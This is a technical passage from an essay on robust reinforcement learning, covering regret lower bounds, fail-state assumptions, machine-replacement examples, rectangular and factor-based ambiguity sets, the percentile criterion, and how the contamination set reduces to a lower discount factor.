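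When $\rho=0.1$, $p=0.8$ and $q=0.2$, the agent in the worst case falls into the bad state after the first step with probability 0.1, and Nature also cuts each chance of recovery by 0.1. The worst-case return is 2.78 with the better action and 2.72 with the other. But the agent never sees the bad state in training, so its experience is the same in both versions and it can only guess which action is better. If it chooses by coin toss, it loses 0.03 per episode on average, and no rule does better in both versions.

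The usual measure of such losses is regret, the total shortfall in worst-case return over training. For an agent that learns, the average shortfall per episode goes to zero, but here it is still 0.03 after a million episodes. Lu and colleagues build longer problems from the same example to prove that every learning algorithm has some case where its regret grows at least in proportion to $\rho HK$.

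A small chance of visiting the bad state barely helps. If the nominal model leads there with probability $2^{-H}$ at each step, an agent with episodes of $H = 30$ steps has about a one in a billion chance per step of reaching it. The difficulty disappears if the designer can put the agent directly into any state, as Panaganti and Kalathil assume, because the agent can try both actions in the bad state.

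### Failure states worth zero

The agent can recover from the bad state in this example, so that state is not a failure state. The agent's loss comes from not knowing how to recover. If recovery were impossible, the agent would have nothing to learn there, and guessing would cause no regret.

The fail-state assumption requires a set of states that give no reward and that the agent never leaves under the nominal model. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, no other state can have a lower value. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, explain why the assumption works for the total variation set. Nature always moves probability towards failure, so it never makes any other state more likely than it was in training. Other states that the agent rarely saw in training therefore stay rare, and in a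 failure state all actions are equally good.

Lu and colleagues make a slightly weaker assumption, vanishing minimal value, which requires only that the lowest worst-case value of any starting state is zero. This allows for a state that is a trap only in the worst case. Suppose a robot can escape a state in the nominal model with probability exactly $\rho$. Nature can remove that chance, so the state's worst-case value is zero.

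When the lowest value is zero, the minimum over the total variation set can be rewritten as

$$\min_{D_{\mathrm{TV}}(p,P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_p[V]=(1-\rho)\min_{p\,\le\,P/(1-\rho)}\mathbb{E}_p[V],$$

where $P$ is the nominal distribution. On the right-hand side, Nature can raise the probability of a next state only by a factor of $1/(1-\rho)$, so it can't use any state that the nominal model rules out. The agent can compute this from training data alone. It doesn't need to know where the failure state is or how it might get there, only that the worst possible value is zero. Under this assumption, Lu and colleagues give an algorithm whose average shortfall falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{K}$.

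Unlike CGRL, the algorithm steers the agent towards gaps in the data during training, by adding a bonus to the estimated value of actions the agent has rarely tried. This is fine in a simulator, where a crash does no harm, but dangerous near a real cliff.

The assumption also determines how much a disaster lowers the return. A failure forfeits only the remaining rewards, so a failure just after the last reward doesn't lower the return at all. A designer who wants failure to matter more has to raise the ordinary rewards. If they all lie between 0.99 and 1 over a hundred steps, a failure halfway through lowers the return by about 50, while all the other differences between policies add up to at most 1.

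A July 2026 revision of the paper by Lu and colleagues has an example from stock control. A shop may owe its customers items up to a set limit. If the backlog exceeds that limit, the shop enters a failure state and receives no reward for the rest of the episode. The model doesn't describe what happens to the shop afterwards. The designer chooses the zero reward by deciding where the limit is and giving any larger backlog the highest possible cost.

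### Later work on the same difficulty

Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction*, extend the problem to several agents that learn together. They prove that support shift again makes regret grow in proportion to the number of episodes, and they adopt the fail-state assumption for the total variation set, calling it standard. They study online learning partly because many agents have no simulator and must learn in the real world, where careless exploration may do irreversible harm. Yet their algorithm also gives a bonus to rarely tried actions, and their guarantee doesn't limit the number of failures during training.

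*Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* (Zheng and Lin, 2025) proves a similar lower bound for games with very many states and adopts the vanishing-minimal-value assumption. Zheng and Lin defend the assumption with examples: soldiers risk death every day, hospital patients may not survive treatment, and players can lose a computer game in any round. They also say that a designer can always satisfy it by adding an isolated failure state, which leaves the best policy in the nominal model unchanged.

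Such a state does change the robust problem, however. If it is added to the hard case above, Nature sends the agent there instead of to the bad state. The worst-case return drops from 2.78 to 2.71 whichever action the agent would take in the bad state, so the regret disappears because that choice no longer affects the score. The 2.71 is a valid guarantee, but if the real world does sometimes put the agent in the bad state, the agent still doesn't know which action to take.

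He et al. limit how different the worst case can be from training, instead of relying on failure states. For every policy, step and state, they divide the probability of being in the state in the worst case by the probability in the nominal model, and take the largest ratio. The number of episodes their algorithm needs grows in proportion to this ratio, and they prove a matching lower bound on regret. The ratio is infinite in the hard case and about 100 million in the variant with a $2^{-30}$ chance of reaching the bad state. A low ratio means that during training the agent has already spent time in every state that matters in the worst case, including any failure states.

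Another way to avoid this problem is to measure the distance between models differently. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, call the earlier assumptions "impractical or hard to justify" when nobody knows the real dynamics. They use the chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler divergences, which are infinite whenever a model gives positive probability to something that the nominal model rules out, so no model in the uncertainty set can send the agent to a state it could never reach in training. Very rare states can still cause trouble, because the number of samples in their guarantee for the Kullback–Leibler set is inversely proportional to the smallest positive transition probability under the robust policy.

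This solution can fail to guard against disasters. If the nominal model gives a fall zero probability, so does every model in the set, however large the radius, and the robust policy takes no account of falls. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2026) includes this restriction in its definition of the ambiguity set, on the grounds that an agent can't observe states outside the nominal support. The restriction makes the learning problem solvable, but only by excluding any disasters that occur in such states.

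### Does the agent have to observe the failure first?

Cohen and Hutter object that a robust agent must first observe the failures it is meant to avoid, and they propose a pessimistic agent with a mentor instead. The puddle experiment is a counterexample to the strong form of this objection. CGRL avoided the puddle without any data from it, because the Lipschitz constants limited how bad the areas missing from the data could be.

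But someone has to supply the constants. In the three-move example, the robot takes the longer route only if $L_r$ is above about 5.9 per metre. Suppose it had estimated $L_r$ from its own records after somebody deleted the puddle data. The records would lack the steepest changes in reward, which were at the puddle's edge, so the estimate could easily be too low. At $L_r=2$ the bounds are 46 for the straight route and 39.4 for the longer one, so CGRL drives through the puddle too. The robot doesn't have to observe this particular failure, but somebody has to know, from physics or from experience with other puddles, how quickly conditions can deteriorate.

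The hard case of Lu and colleagues supports the objection more directly. Their agent has no knowledge that links one state to another, so it learns nothing about the bad state from a million episodes in the good one. It also can't avoid the bad state, because nature moves it there whatever it does. Its score depends on how it acts there, and a limit on how bad a state can be is enough for avoiding the state but not for acting well in it.

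The strong form of the objection fails again when the failure state is worth zero. The agent can learn the robust policy without ever seeing the failure, because the designer has already told it what failure is worth, which is all it needs to know. But that policy may do little to avoid a failure that never occurs in the nominal model. In CGRL, the penalty grows with distance from the data, which gives the robot a reason to stay near familiar states. In the total variation set, Nature can add the same probability $\rho$ of failure to every action, however far the robot is from the cliff.

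## Machine replacement: how the ambiguity set makes an agent too cautious

An ambiguity set can leave out a real danger, as it does when the records contain no falls, but it can also include combinations of bad luck that would hardly ever occur. The agent then gives up reward to protect itself against them. We can measure this loss in a standard problem about repairing a machine.

### The repair problem

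Delage and Mannor introduced the machine replacement problem in 2010, and Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018) use it in *Robust Markov Decision Process* to compare two kinds of ambiguity set. The problem has ten states: eight stages of wear, a normal repair and a long repair. At each step the owner either repairs the machine or does nothing. The reward is 20 in each of the first seven stages of wear and 0 in the eighth, when the machine has broken down. It is 18 during a normal repair and 10 during a long one. The discount factor is 0.8.

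No failure in this problem is permanent, because the owner can repair a broken machine. The problem therefore measures how much return an agent loses by being cautious, but not how well caution prevents an irreversible loss.

Both ambiguity sets allow each probability to differ from its nominal value by at most 0.05, 0.07 or 0.09. One set is state-wise rectangular, so Nature picks the worst probabilities for each state separately. In the other, which is factor-based, every transition distribution is a fixed mixture of twelve shared distributions called factors. Nature can change only the factors, and a change to one affects every state that uses it.

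Here are the returns, as a percentage of what the nominal policy earns under the nominal model:

| Policy and model | Deviation 0.05 | Deviation 0.07 | Deviation 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal policy, worst case in the factor-based set | 94.40 | 92.21 | 90.04 |
| Nominal policy, worst case in the state-wise set | 91.74 | 88.56 | 85.46 |
| Robust policy for the state-wise set, worst case in that set | 91.90 | 89.09 | 86.62 |
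| Robust policy for the state-wise set, nominal model | 99.28 | 98.53 | 97.81 |

With the factor-based set, the robust policy is the same as the nominal policy at all three sizes. With the state-wise set, the two policies differ. At a deviation of 0.09, the robust policy's return is 2.19 points lower than the nominal policy's under the nominal model and 1.16 points higher in the worst case. At 0.05, it is 0.72 points lower under the nominal model and 0.16 points higher in the worst case. This robust policy also chooses some actions at random, which may be hard to explain to the person who maintains the machine.

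Goyal and Grand-Clement also drew 10,000 random models in which every probability was within 0.09 of its nominal value. The nominal policy earned 97.6 on average, and the robust policy for the state-wise set earned 95.8. So the owner is better off ignoring the uncertainty unless something pushes the probabilities in the worst direction.

The second example does have a failure state. A doctor chooses a low, medium or high dose for a patient. Higher doses earn less because they are more invasive, and death is permanent and earns nothing. With a deviation of only 0.05, the nominal policy's worst-case return in the state-wise set drops from 100 to 45.75. The robust policy raises this to 52.09, but its return under the nominal model is 8.52 points lower. This is a much better trade-off than in the repair problem, though part of the difference may come from the higher discount factor of 0.95. The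 results are returns, not death rates, so we can't tell from them how many deaths the caution would prevent.

### Repairing one state early

*Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes* (Yu and Xu, 2015) studies a machine that passes through 50 states, with uncertain costs but known transition probabilities. A repair costs about 130 in any state. Doing nothing in state 50 costs 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 28.

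The nominal policy never repairs the machine. The robust policy repairs it in state 49 to avoid state 50, while Yu and Xu's own method waits for state 50 and repairs it there. Over 10,000 runs, the average discounted cost was 0.0018 for the nominal policy, 0.0029 for the robust policy and 0.0023 for Yu and Xu's method. The robust policy thus cost about 60% more than the nominal one. All three figures are small because the first cost comes after about fifty steps.

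The ambiguity set for state 50 extends four standard deviations from the mean, so doing nothing there may cost up to about 213. This explains why the robust policy rejects doing nothing in state 50, but not why it repairs the machine a state early. By the same rule, a repair in state 50 costs at most about 143, and one more step of discounting reduces this to 114, which is less than the average cost of a repair in state 49. On these figures, a robust policy should also wait until state 50, so the early repair probably comes from some other detail of the set's construction.

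Yu and Xu's method also uses the information that the cost falls in a central interval with a probability of 60% to 70%. Only the mean cost affects the expected return, so this information helps by shrinking the set of possible means. By my arithmetic, the highest possible mean for doing nothing in state 50 falls from 213 to about 160. In a second test, the cost had two separate peaks. A set that described each peak separately led to no repair, and the average cost dropped to 0.0019. Both sets require more information about costs, and data on costs are scarcest in rare states.

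### When every state is at its worst

A rectangular set contains the model in which every state has its worst transition probabilities at the same time. Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, object that this rarely happens in practice. If each of ten states has a 10% chance of being at its worst, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are at their worst together is one in ten billion.

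Real errors often have a common cause, and then it matters which way the cause pushes. Suppose a machine has to get through a cold start and a hot run to finish a job, and nobody knows how thick its oil is. Thick oil is bad for the cold start and good for the hot run. The machine breaks down in the cold start with probability $0.1+x$ and in the hot run with probability $0.1-x$, where $x$ lies between −0.08 and 0.08. The chance of finishing the job is

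$$(0.9-x)(0.9+x)=0.81-x^2,$$

which is never below 80.4%. The smallest rectangular set that contains these models also allows both breakdown probabilities to be 0.18, as if the oil were thick and thin at once. The worst-case chance of finishing is then only 67.2%. If a finished job pays 100 and the owner could hire another machine for a certain profit of 75, the robust policy for the rectangular set hires the other machine, although using the owner's machine is worth at least 80.

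If the oil is simply dirty, however, it is bad for both stages, so both breakdown probabilities are $0.1+x$ and the worst case is 67.2% with or without the rectangular set. The rectangular set is too pessimistic when errors are independent or offset each other, but not when a single cause makes everything worse, as in many disasters.

### Factor-based sets

Factor-based sets look like a natural remedy because they tie the states together. Goyal and Grand-Clement prove that if Nature can choose each factor separately, one can efficiently compute a robust policy that needs no randomization. They present their sets as less conservative than state-wise ones, and the table seems to support this claim.

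But a later result changes how we should read the table. Grand-Clément's 2026 lecture notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove that when rewards don't depend on the next state, tying the states together through factors makes no difference to the worst case. Every policy that depends only on the current state has the same worst-case return in a factor-based set as in the smallest state-action-wise rectangular set around it. The reason is visible in Nature's problem. If $u_{sa}(i)$ is the fixed weight of factor $w_i$ for action $a$ in state $s$, and $v$ gives the value of each next state, then

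$$\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{sa}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,v(s')=\sum_i u_{sa}(i)\,\min_{w_i}\sum_{s'}w_i(s')\,v(s').$$

The worst choice of $w_i$ on the right-hand side is the same for every state and action. The weights are never negative, so a worse factor can't help any state. Nature can therefore make every factor as bad as possible, which gives every state its own worst distribution. This kind of set can describe dirty oil but not thick oil.

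The gap in the table probably comes from the size of the sets. It can't come from rewards that depend on the next state, because the repair problem has none. Besides the limit on each probability, Goyal and Grand-Clement limit the total deviation. With a deviation size of $\tau$, the total is at most $\sqrt{10}\,\tau$ for each factor, and at most $\sqrt{20}\,\tau$ for each state with its two actions together. If a policy always takes the same action in a state, Nature can use the state's whole allowance on that action, which is 1.41 times what the factor-based set allows. The nominal policy's losses are between 1.46 and 1.48 times as large in the state-wise set, which is close to that ratio.

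A factor-based set may still be useful because it pools data. If ten states share a factor, the records from all ten help to estimate it, so the set can be smaller. When rewards depend on the next state, the ties between states can matter because the worst next state may differ between states, but the method then no longer works in general. The lecture notes prove that computing a fixed policy's worst-case return is NP-hard even with a single factor, and that the best policy may need to remember the past.

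### A cap on the number of deviations

Mannor and colleagues instead keep the range of each state as it is and limit how many states can deviate from the nominal model. If state $s$ deviates with probability $\alpha_s$, independently of the others, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the number of deviating states is at most

$$D=A+\frac{L}{3}\left(1+\sqrt{1+\frac{18A}{L}}\right),\qquad A=\sum_s\alpha_s,\quad L=\ln\frac1\delta.$$

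At 95% confidence, this gives a cap of 4 deviating states when there are ten states that each deviate with probability 10%, and a cap of 68 when there are 1,000 that each deviate with probability 5%. A rectangular set would allow all 1,000 to deviate at once, so the cap rules out more deviations as the number of states grows.

The cap relies heavily on the states shifting independently. If one cause shifts all ten states together with probability 10%, a cap of 4 holds with only 90% confidence, and the agent is unprepared for the worst of the cases where it fails.

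Computing the robust policy is also NP-hard in general if Nature fixes the deviating states in advance. Mannor and colleagues give an efficient method for a different version, in which the cap applies to time steps and the agent learns after each step whether the probabilities deviated. The agent then plans using its current state and the number of deviations Nature has left. Such feedback is realistic for a helicopter pilot who can see a storm, but less so for a machine's owner, who usually can't tell whether sudden wear came from different probabilities or bad luck. The lecture notes call this extra information a significant departure from the usual model.

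The method was tested on a simulated shop that orders stock for 100 days. About ten customers come on a normal day, but on some days there is a rush of twenty. When the cap was close to the expected number of rushes, the policy did about as well as one computed from the true probability of a rush. Both the nominal policy, with a cap of 0, and the fully cautious one, with a cap of 100, did worse. The simulated rushes were independent from day to day, which matches the theory's assumption.

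If a loss is irreversible, however, a single deviation may be enough to cause it. With a cap of one, Nature can still save its only deviation for the edge of the cliff, so the agent stays careful there and relaxes elsewhere, which seems right. But once Nature has used that deviation, the agent follows the nominal policy from then on, and would walk along the cliff with no allowance for a second one.

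### What a 95% set guarantees

The other source of excess caution is the size of the set. A set $\mathcal{P}$ that contains the true model $\tilde P$ with probability 95% guarantees the robust policy $\pi$ its worst-case return $W$ with at least that probability, because $W$ is the minimum over the set:

$$\Pr\big[R(\pi,\tilde P)\ge W\big]\;\ge\;\Pr\big[\tilde P\in\mathcal{P}\big]\;\ge\;0.95.$$

The proof doesn't need rectangularity. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, state it in this general form.

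The first inequality can be very loose, because a model outside the set may also give a return above $W$, or even a higher return than the nominal model. Behzadian and colleagues give an example with a single step and three possible outcomes, with returns of 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The probabilities estimated from the data are about 0.48, 0.48 and 0.04. The smallest set of the standard shape that contains the true model with probability 80% guarantees a return of only −0.06.

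A return of −0.06 means the bad outcome has a probability of about 25%. Given the data, the chance that its true probability is that high is only about 0.3%. The designer asked for 80% confidence and got a guarantee that holds with 99.7% confidence. The standard set is larger than necessary because it must also cover the uncertainty about which of the two good outcomes will occur. That uncertainty is large but doesn't affect the return.

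Behzadian and colleagues change the shape of the set so that it is narrow in the direction that affects the return and wide in the others. With about the same volume, the new set guarantees 0.16. (An exact calculation puts the highest possible guarantee at about 0.15, so their figure is probably slightly off because they worked from random samples.)

Rectangularity adds to the excess caution when there are many states. Suppose the return depends on the sum of ten independent errors, one per state, each normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. The usual way to contain all ten with 95% confidence is to give each state a 99.5% confidence interval, which extends $2.81\,\sigma$ either way. A rectangular set allows all ten errors to be at their worst at once, so the worst-case loss is $28\,\sigma$. But independent errors partly cancel, so with 95% confidence the actual loss is no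 more than $5.2\,\sigma$.

### The percentile criterion

The percentile criterion asks directly for what the designer wants, which is the highest return that a policy reaches with a chosen confidence:

$$\max_{\pi}\max_{y}\;\Big\{\,y:\Pr\big[R(\pi,\tilde P)\ge y\big]\ge1-\delta\,\Big\}.$$

At $\delta=0.05$ the return must be at least $y$ in 95% of the plausible models, weighted by their probability. At $\delta=0$ the criterion becomes the worst-case return over all the plausible models, and as $\delta$ approaches 0.5 the criterion approaches the median return.

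Delage and Mannor showed that solving this problem exactly is NP-hard, so Behzadian and colleagues use robust decision processes to approximate it. They first solve the nominal problem to find out which next states are valuable. For each state and action they then choose the shape of the set that varies least in value, and finally they make the set just large enough to contain the true model with the required probability. They prove that the resulting guarantee falls short of the best possible one by at most

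$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{s,a}\,\beta_{sa},$$

where $\beta_{sa}$ is the difference between the highest and lowest expected value that the set allows for action $a$ in state $s$. At the repair problem's discount factor of 0.8 the multiplier is 5, and at 0.99 it is 100. Their sets are still rectangular, so the method reduces the waste within each state but doesn't stop the worst cases from adding up across states.

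The criterion also ignores how bad the remaining 5% of models are. Suppose models in which a breakdown ruins the machine for good have a total probability of 4%, and in the other 96% the owner can always repair it cheaply. At 95% confidence, the best policy may be to skip maintenance, because the criterion can leave out the 4%. At 99% confidence it can leave out only 1%, so the policy has to take ruin into account. For an irreversible loss, the choice of confidence level may therefore matter more than anything else in the calculation. As with worst-case return, the guarantee covers only the expected return.

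### Too much caution can lower the guarantee

The cautious policies so far did worse on average but better in their own worst case. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, September 2026) suggests that excessive caution can lower even a guaranteed level of performance. Li, Panda and Xiang trained agents with different degrees of risk aversion and calculated a certified lower bound for each, a level of performance that the agent should keep with high probability even if an adversary distorts its observations within a given budget.

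In training, the agents maximised

$$\frac1\beta\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta X}\big]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}[X]+\frac{\beta}{2}\mathrm{Var}[X],$$

where $X$ is the total reward and $\beta$ is negative, so that a variable reward counts for less than a steady one. This is closely related to worst-case return. The lecture notes show that the left-hand side equals a minimum over all alternative distributions of the reward, in which Nature pays a penalty for moving away from the nominal one. A more negative $\beta$ makes the penalty smaller, which has much the same effect as enlarging an ambiguity set.

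In a simulated moon landing, the certified bounds rose as $\beta$ decreased from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. Li and colleagues found the same rise and fall in a pole-balancing task and in a machine replacement problem with ten levels of wear, where maintenance costs 2 before a breakdown and 5 after one.

The best policy is to repair the machine once its wear passes some threshold, and a more risk-averse agent has a lower threshold. Repairing early makes the agent less likely to miss a needed repair because it misread the wear. But if the threshold is too low, the agent keeps paying for unneeded maintenance, and these costs outweigh the protection.

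The adversary in these experiments changes what the agent observes but not the machine's true state or transition probabilities, and the calculation assumes that it distorts only the first observation. So the result isn't direct evidence about ambiguity sets of transition models. A robust policy can't show this fall within the set it was computed for, because by definition no other policy has a higher worst-case return there. The fall can happen when the agent prepares for a larger set of dangers than it faces. In the repair problem, for example, the nominal policy has the highest worst-case return in the factor-based set. If that set describes the real uncertainty, the more cautious policy for the state-wise set has a lower return under the nominal model and no better worst-case guarantee.

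## When every action might lead to disaster: the contamination set

A larger contamination set can make the agent more reckless, whereas a larger ambiguity set made it more cautious in the repair problems. Nature can cause a disaster after any action, so an agent that plans for the worst case gains little by avoiding preventable disasters.

### The definition

If $P_{sa}$ is the nominal distribution over next states after action $a$ in state $s$, the contamination set is

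$$\mathcal{P}_{sa}=\{(1-R)\,P_{sa}+R\,q\;:\;q\text{ is any distribution over the states}\}.$$

With probability $1-R$ the next state follows the nominal model, and with probability $R$ Nature chooses it. (This $R$, the usual symbol, is unrelated to the return $R(\pi,P)$.) In the worst case, Nature always chooses the state with the lowest value, which for the delivery robot is "wrecked". At $R=0.1$, the ramp's probabilities for ready, delayed and wrecked change from 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 to 0.81, 0.072 and 0.118. In the corridor, the probability of being wrecked rises from 0 to 0.1.

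The idea comes from a 1965 paper by the statistician Peter Huber on tests that still work when a small share of the data is arbitrary. Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, used it for agents that learn from a single stream of experience. After each step, their agent compares its estimate for the action it took with

$$r+\gamma(1-R)\,V(s')+\gamma R\,\min_{x}V(x),$$

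where $s'$ is the state it reached and $V$ is its current table of values. This takes no more memory than ordinary Q-learning, and they prove that it learns as fast, up to a constant factor. *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise adopts the set partly because its worst case is so easy to compute. It is still in use: Banerjee and Tsukamoto (2026), in *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning*, train a language model to read a description of a maze and supply starting values for the same algorithm.

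### Why the penalty cancels

If rewards depend only on the current state and action, the robust Bellman equation for this set is

$$v(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma(1-R)\sum_{s'}P_{sa}(s')\,v(s')\Big]+\gamma R\,\min_{x}v(x).$$

The last term, the penalty for Nature's interference, is the same for every state and action. It also shifts all the values $v(s')$ inside the brackets by the same amount, so it can't make one action better than another.

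To see this exactly, let $u$ be the optimal value function of an ordinary agent with the same rewards, the nominal model and the discount factor $\gamma(1-R)$. Substituting $v(s)=u(s)+k$ into the equation gives $k=\gamma(1-R)k+\gamma R\,(\min_x u(x)+k)$, and therefore

$$v(s)=u(s)+\frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}\,\min_x u(x).$$

So the robust policy is the ordinary optimal policy for the nominal model with a lower discount factor. Wang, Ho and Petrik (2023), in *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee*, prove this and present it as a sign of how limited the set is. (The last lines of their proof drop a factor of $\gamma R$ from the constant, which doesn't affect the conclusion.)

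*An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes the penalty as independent of the policy. This is true if the lowest-valued state is a failure state, whose value no policy can change. Otherwise, a policy might raise the lowest value, and with it the value of every other state. The result still holds, because the policy that is optimal for $u$ maximizes the value of every state at once, including the lowest-valued one.

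For the delivery robot, $\gamma(1-R)$ is $0.9\times0.9=0.81$. Under the contamination set, the corridor's value falls from 30 to 15.8 and the ramp's from 31.9 to 18.3, so the ramp's lead grows from 1.9 to 2.5. The robot therefore still chooses the ramp, which it gave up under the interval set.

Wang and Zou trained agents in simulators where the next state was sometimes random, then tested them without that randomness on crossing a frozen lake and balancing a pole. The robust agent earned much more reward than an ordinary one. But the result above implies that an ordinary agent with discount factor $\gamma(1-R)$ would eventually learn the same policy, so the gain is not evidence that the robust agent had learned where the dangers were.

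### Certain failure after thirty steps

Suppose $\gamma=0.99$ and $R=0.1$, so the lower discount factor is 0.891. The failure state gives a reward of −0.1 at every step forever, so its value is −10. The agent can choose a safe action, which gives a reward of 0 and leaves it in the same state, or a risky action, which gives an immediate reward of 1 but makes failure unavoidable after 30 steps.

Under the nominal model, always taking the safe action is worth 0 and the risky action is worth $1-10\times0.99^{30}\approx-6.4$, so an ordinary agent refuses the risky action.

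The worst-case value of the safe action satisfies $v=0.99\,(0.9\,v-0.1\times10)$, which gives about −9.1. The same calculation along the thirty steps of the road gives about −8.1 for the risky action. The robust agent therefore chooses the risky action, which is certain to fail.

| | Safe action | Risky action |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal model, discount factor 0.99 | 0 | −6.4 |
| Worst case, discount factor 0.99 | −9.1 | −8.1 |
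| Nominal model, discount factor 0.891 | 0 | 0.97 |

The gap between the two actions is 0.97 in both the second and the third row, as the formula for $v$ requires.

An agent that expects disaster whatever it does gives little weight to later harm. In the worst case, even an agent that always takes the safe action has a 10% chance of disaster at every step, so its chance of lasting thirty steps is about 4%. The failure at the end of the road matters only in those few runs, and even then only slightly, because another spell of safe behaviour is worth −9.1, just 0.9 more than failure. After discounting, the failure lowers the value of the risky action by about 0.03, while the immediate reward raises it by 1.

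A larger penalty would eventually change the agent's mind. The table gives the loss that failure must represent before the agent refuses a reward of 1:

| Steps before failure | Nominal model | $R=0.01$ | $R=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 2.03 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 2.43 | 34.6 |
| 30 | 1.35 | 3.64 | 348 |
| 100 | 2.73 | 14.9 | 1.1 million |

With a loss of 10 and $R=0.1$, the agent would accept certain failure even on the next step. The harm would still be delayed, because it consists of small losses spread over an endless future.

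If disaster struck on one step in ten whatever the agent did, the risky action would be the right choice. But the ambiguity set also contains the nominal model, in which the safe action never leads to failure. The robust policy gains about 1 in the worst case, but under the nominal model it loses 6.4 and makes an avoidable failure certain. The agent switches to the risky action once $R$ exceeds about 2.5%.

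The total variation set of radius 0.1 has the same problem. Each action in this example has only one possible next state under the nominal model, so that set contains exactly the same distributions as the contamination set. The bounds from the cliff route don't help either, because every policy has the same worst-case failure probability, 100%.

### A shorter horizon as a source of robustness

Some researchers find the same equivalence useful. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that learn from a fixed batch of records. It shows that lowering the discount factor amounts to planning for the worst model in a contamination set, so a designer can get a form of pessimism by changing one number.

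In their guarantee, $R$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of records. The resulting policy's shortfall, measured with the original discount factor, also shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$ if the records cover what the best policy would do. With enough data, $R$ would drop below 2.5%, and the agent in the thirty-step example would refuse the risky action.

If $R$ stays fixed, the guarantees are much weaker. Hu and colleagues quote an earlier bound on how much changing the discount factor can distort a policy's return. For a change from 0.99 to 0.891, the bound allows a loss of 91 times the largest reward, although no policy can earn more than 100 times that reward. They say the bound is usually very loose in practice.

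In *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024) want an agent to maximise its worst-case return while keeping other worst-case totals, such as a score for safe driving, above set thresholds. They make the fail-state assumption, so the lowest value is zero and the penalty disappears. They conclude that a smaller discount factor, which shortens the effective horizon, gives more robustness.

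Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simulated racing car with constraints against driving slowly and against driving on the edge of the track. The baseline agent had a discount factor of 0.95. Two others had 0.925 and 0.90, which correspond to $R$ of about 2.6% and 5.3%. They then changed the car's power, inertia, braking and steering. The agents with lower discount factors met the constraints better, and under some changes to the steering they also had a higher return. The results are averages over only three random seeds.

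This is compatible with the thirty-step example, because a lower discount factor reduces the weight of everything distant, good or bad. Suppose an investment costs 1 now and pays 10 after thirty steps. The ordinary agent values it at 6.4, while an agent with discount factor 0.891 values it at −0.7 and declines. Declining is sensible if something may go wrong at every step, since the chance of collecting the money is only about 4%. A short horizon also does little harm when the dangers are close. A car at the edge of the track can leave it within a few steps, so even the agent with the shortest horizon has a reason to steer away.

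Zhang and colleagues advise designers to lower the discount factor only while computing the policy, and to keep the original when setting safety thresholds and testing the agent. Suppose the car earns 1 for every safe step and the safety threshold for its discounted total is 8. At a discount factor of 0.95 the total can't exceed 20, so the car has to drive safely about 40% of the time. At 0.90 the total can't exceed 10, so the same threshold requires 80%. If the designer recalculated the threshold for the lower discount factor, it would drop to 4 and the requirement would return to 40%. Part of the racing car's improvement may therefore come from stricter constraints.

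The advice about tests matters even more when failures are delayed. In the thirty-step example, a test under the nominal model with a discount factor of 0.891 gives the risky action a value of 0.97, compared with 0 for the alternative. With a discount factor of 0.99, the risky action's value is −6.4.

A threshold alone would be fragile protection here. Suppose the agent earns 1 towards a safety total for each step before failure. With a discount factor of 0.891, the total is 9.17 for the safe action and 8.89 for the risky one, so a threshold must fall between these two numbers to rule out the risky action and still allow the safe one. With a discount factor of 0.99, the totals are 100 and 26, so a much wider range of thresholds would work.

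### Limiting what Nature can do

The penalty cancels because Nature can send the agent to any state from anywhere, with the same probability after every action and at every step, and because the reward doesn't depend on the next state. Changing any of these assumptions can again give the agent a reason to avoid danger.

Hwang and Hong (2023), in *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning*, drop the first one. They point out that a gust of wind can push a drone to a nearby position but not to an arbitrary one. In their version, Nature can move the agent only to a neighbouring state, meaning one that at least one action can reach in a single step under the nominal model. The penalty becomes

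$$\gamma R\,\min_{x\in N_s}v(x),$$

where $N_s$ is the set of neighbours of $s$. It now varies from state to state, so the agent has a reason to stay away from places with dangerous neighbours. Within one state it is still the same for every action, because $N_s$ pools the neighbours for all actions.

Hwang and Hong tested this on a grid where the shortest route to the goal runs along a cliff. An ordinary agent learned to walk right beside the edge, while an agent with the neighbour-restricted set learned to keep its distance. The agent with the plain contamination set did not learn the safer route. They explain that implausible jumps made it overestimate the danger everywhere, not just near the cliff. The equivalence suggests the same cause, because this agent was solving the nominal problem with a lower discount factor, and the nominal problem includes no chance of slipping off the edge.

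These are the values in the thirty-step example under several versions of the set, with $R=0.1$ unless stated otherwise:

| What Nature can do | Assumption it breaks | Safe action | Risky action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the agent anywhere | None | −9.1 | −8.1 |
| Send it to states that some action can reach | Same worst state from everywhere | −6.8 | −6.4 |
| Send it to states that the chosen action can reach | Same worst state for every action | 0 | −6.4 |
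| Send it anywhere, but with $R=0.01$ after the safe action | Same $R$ for every action | −5.0 | −8.1 |
| Send it anywhere, but at one step only | Interference at every step | −1.0 | −6.6 |

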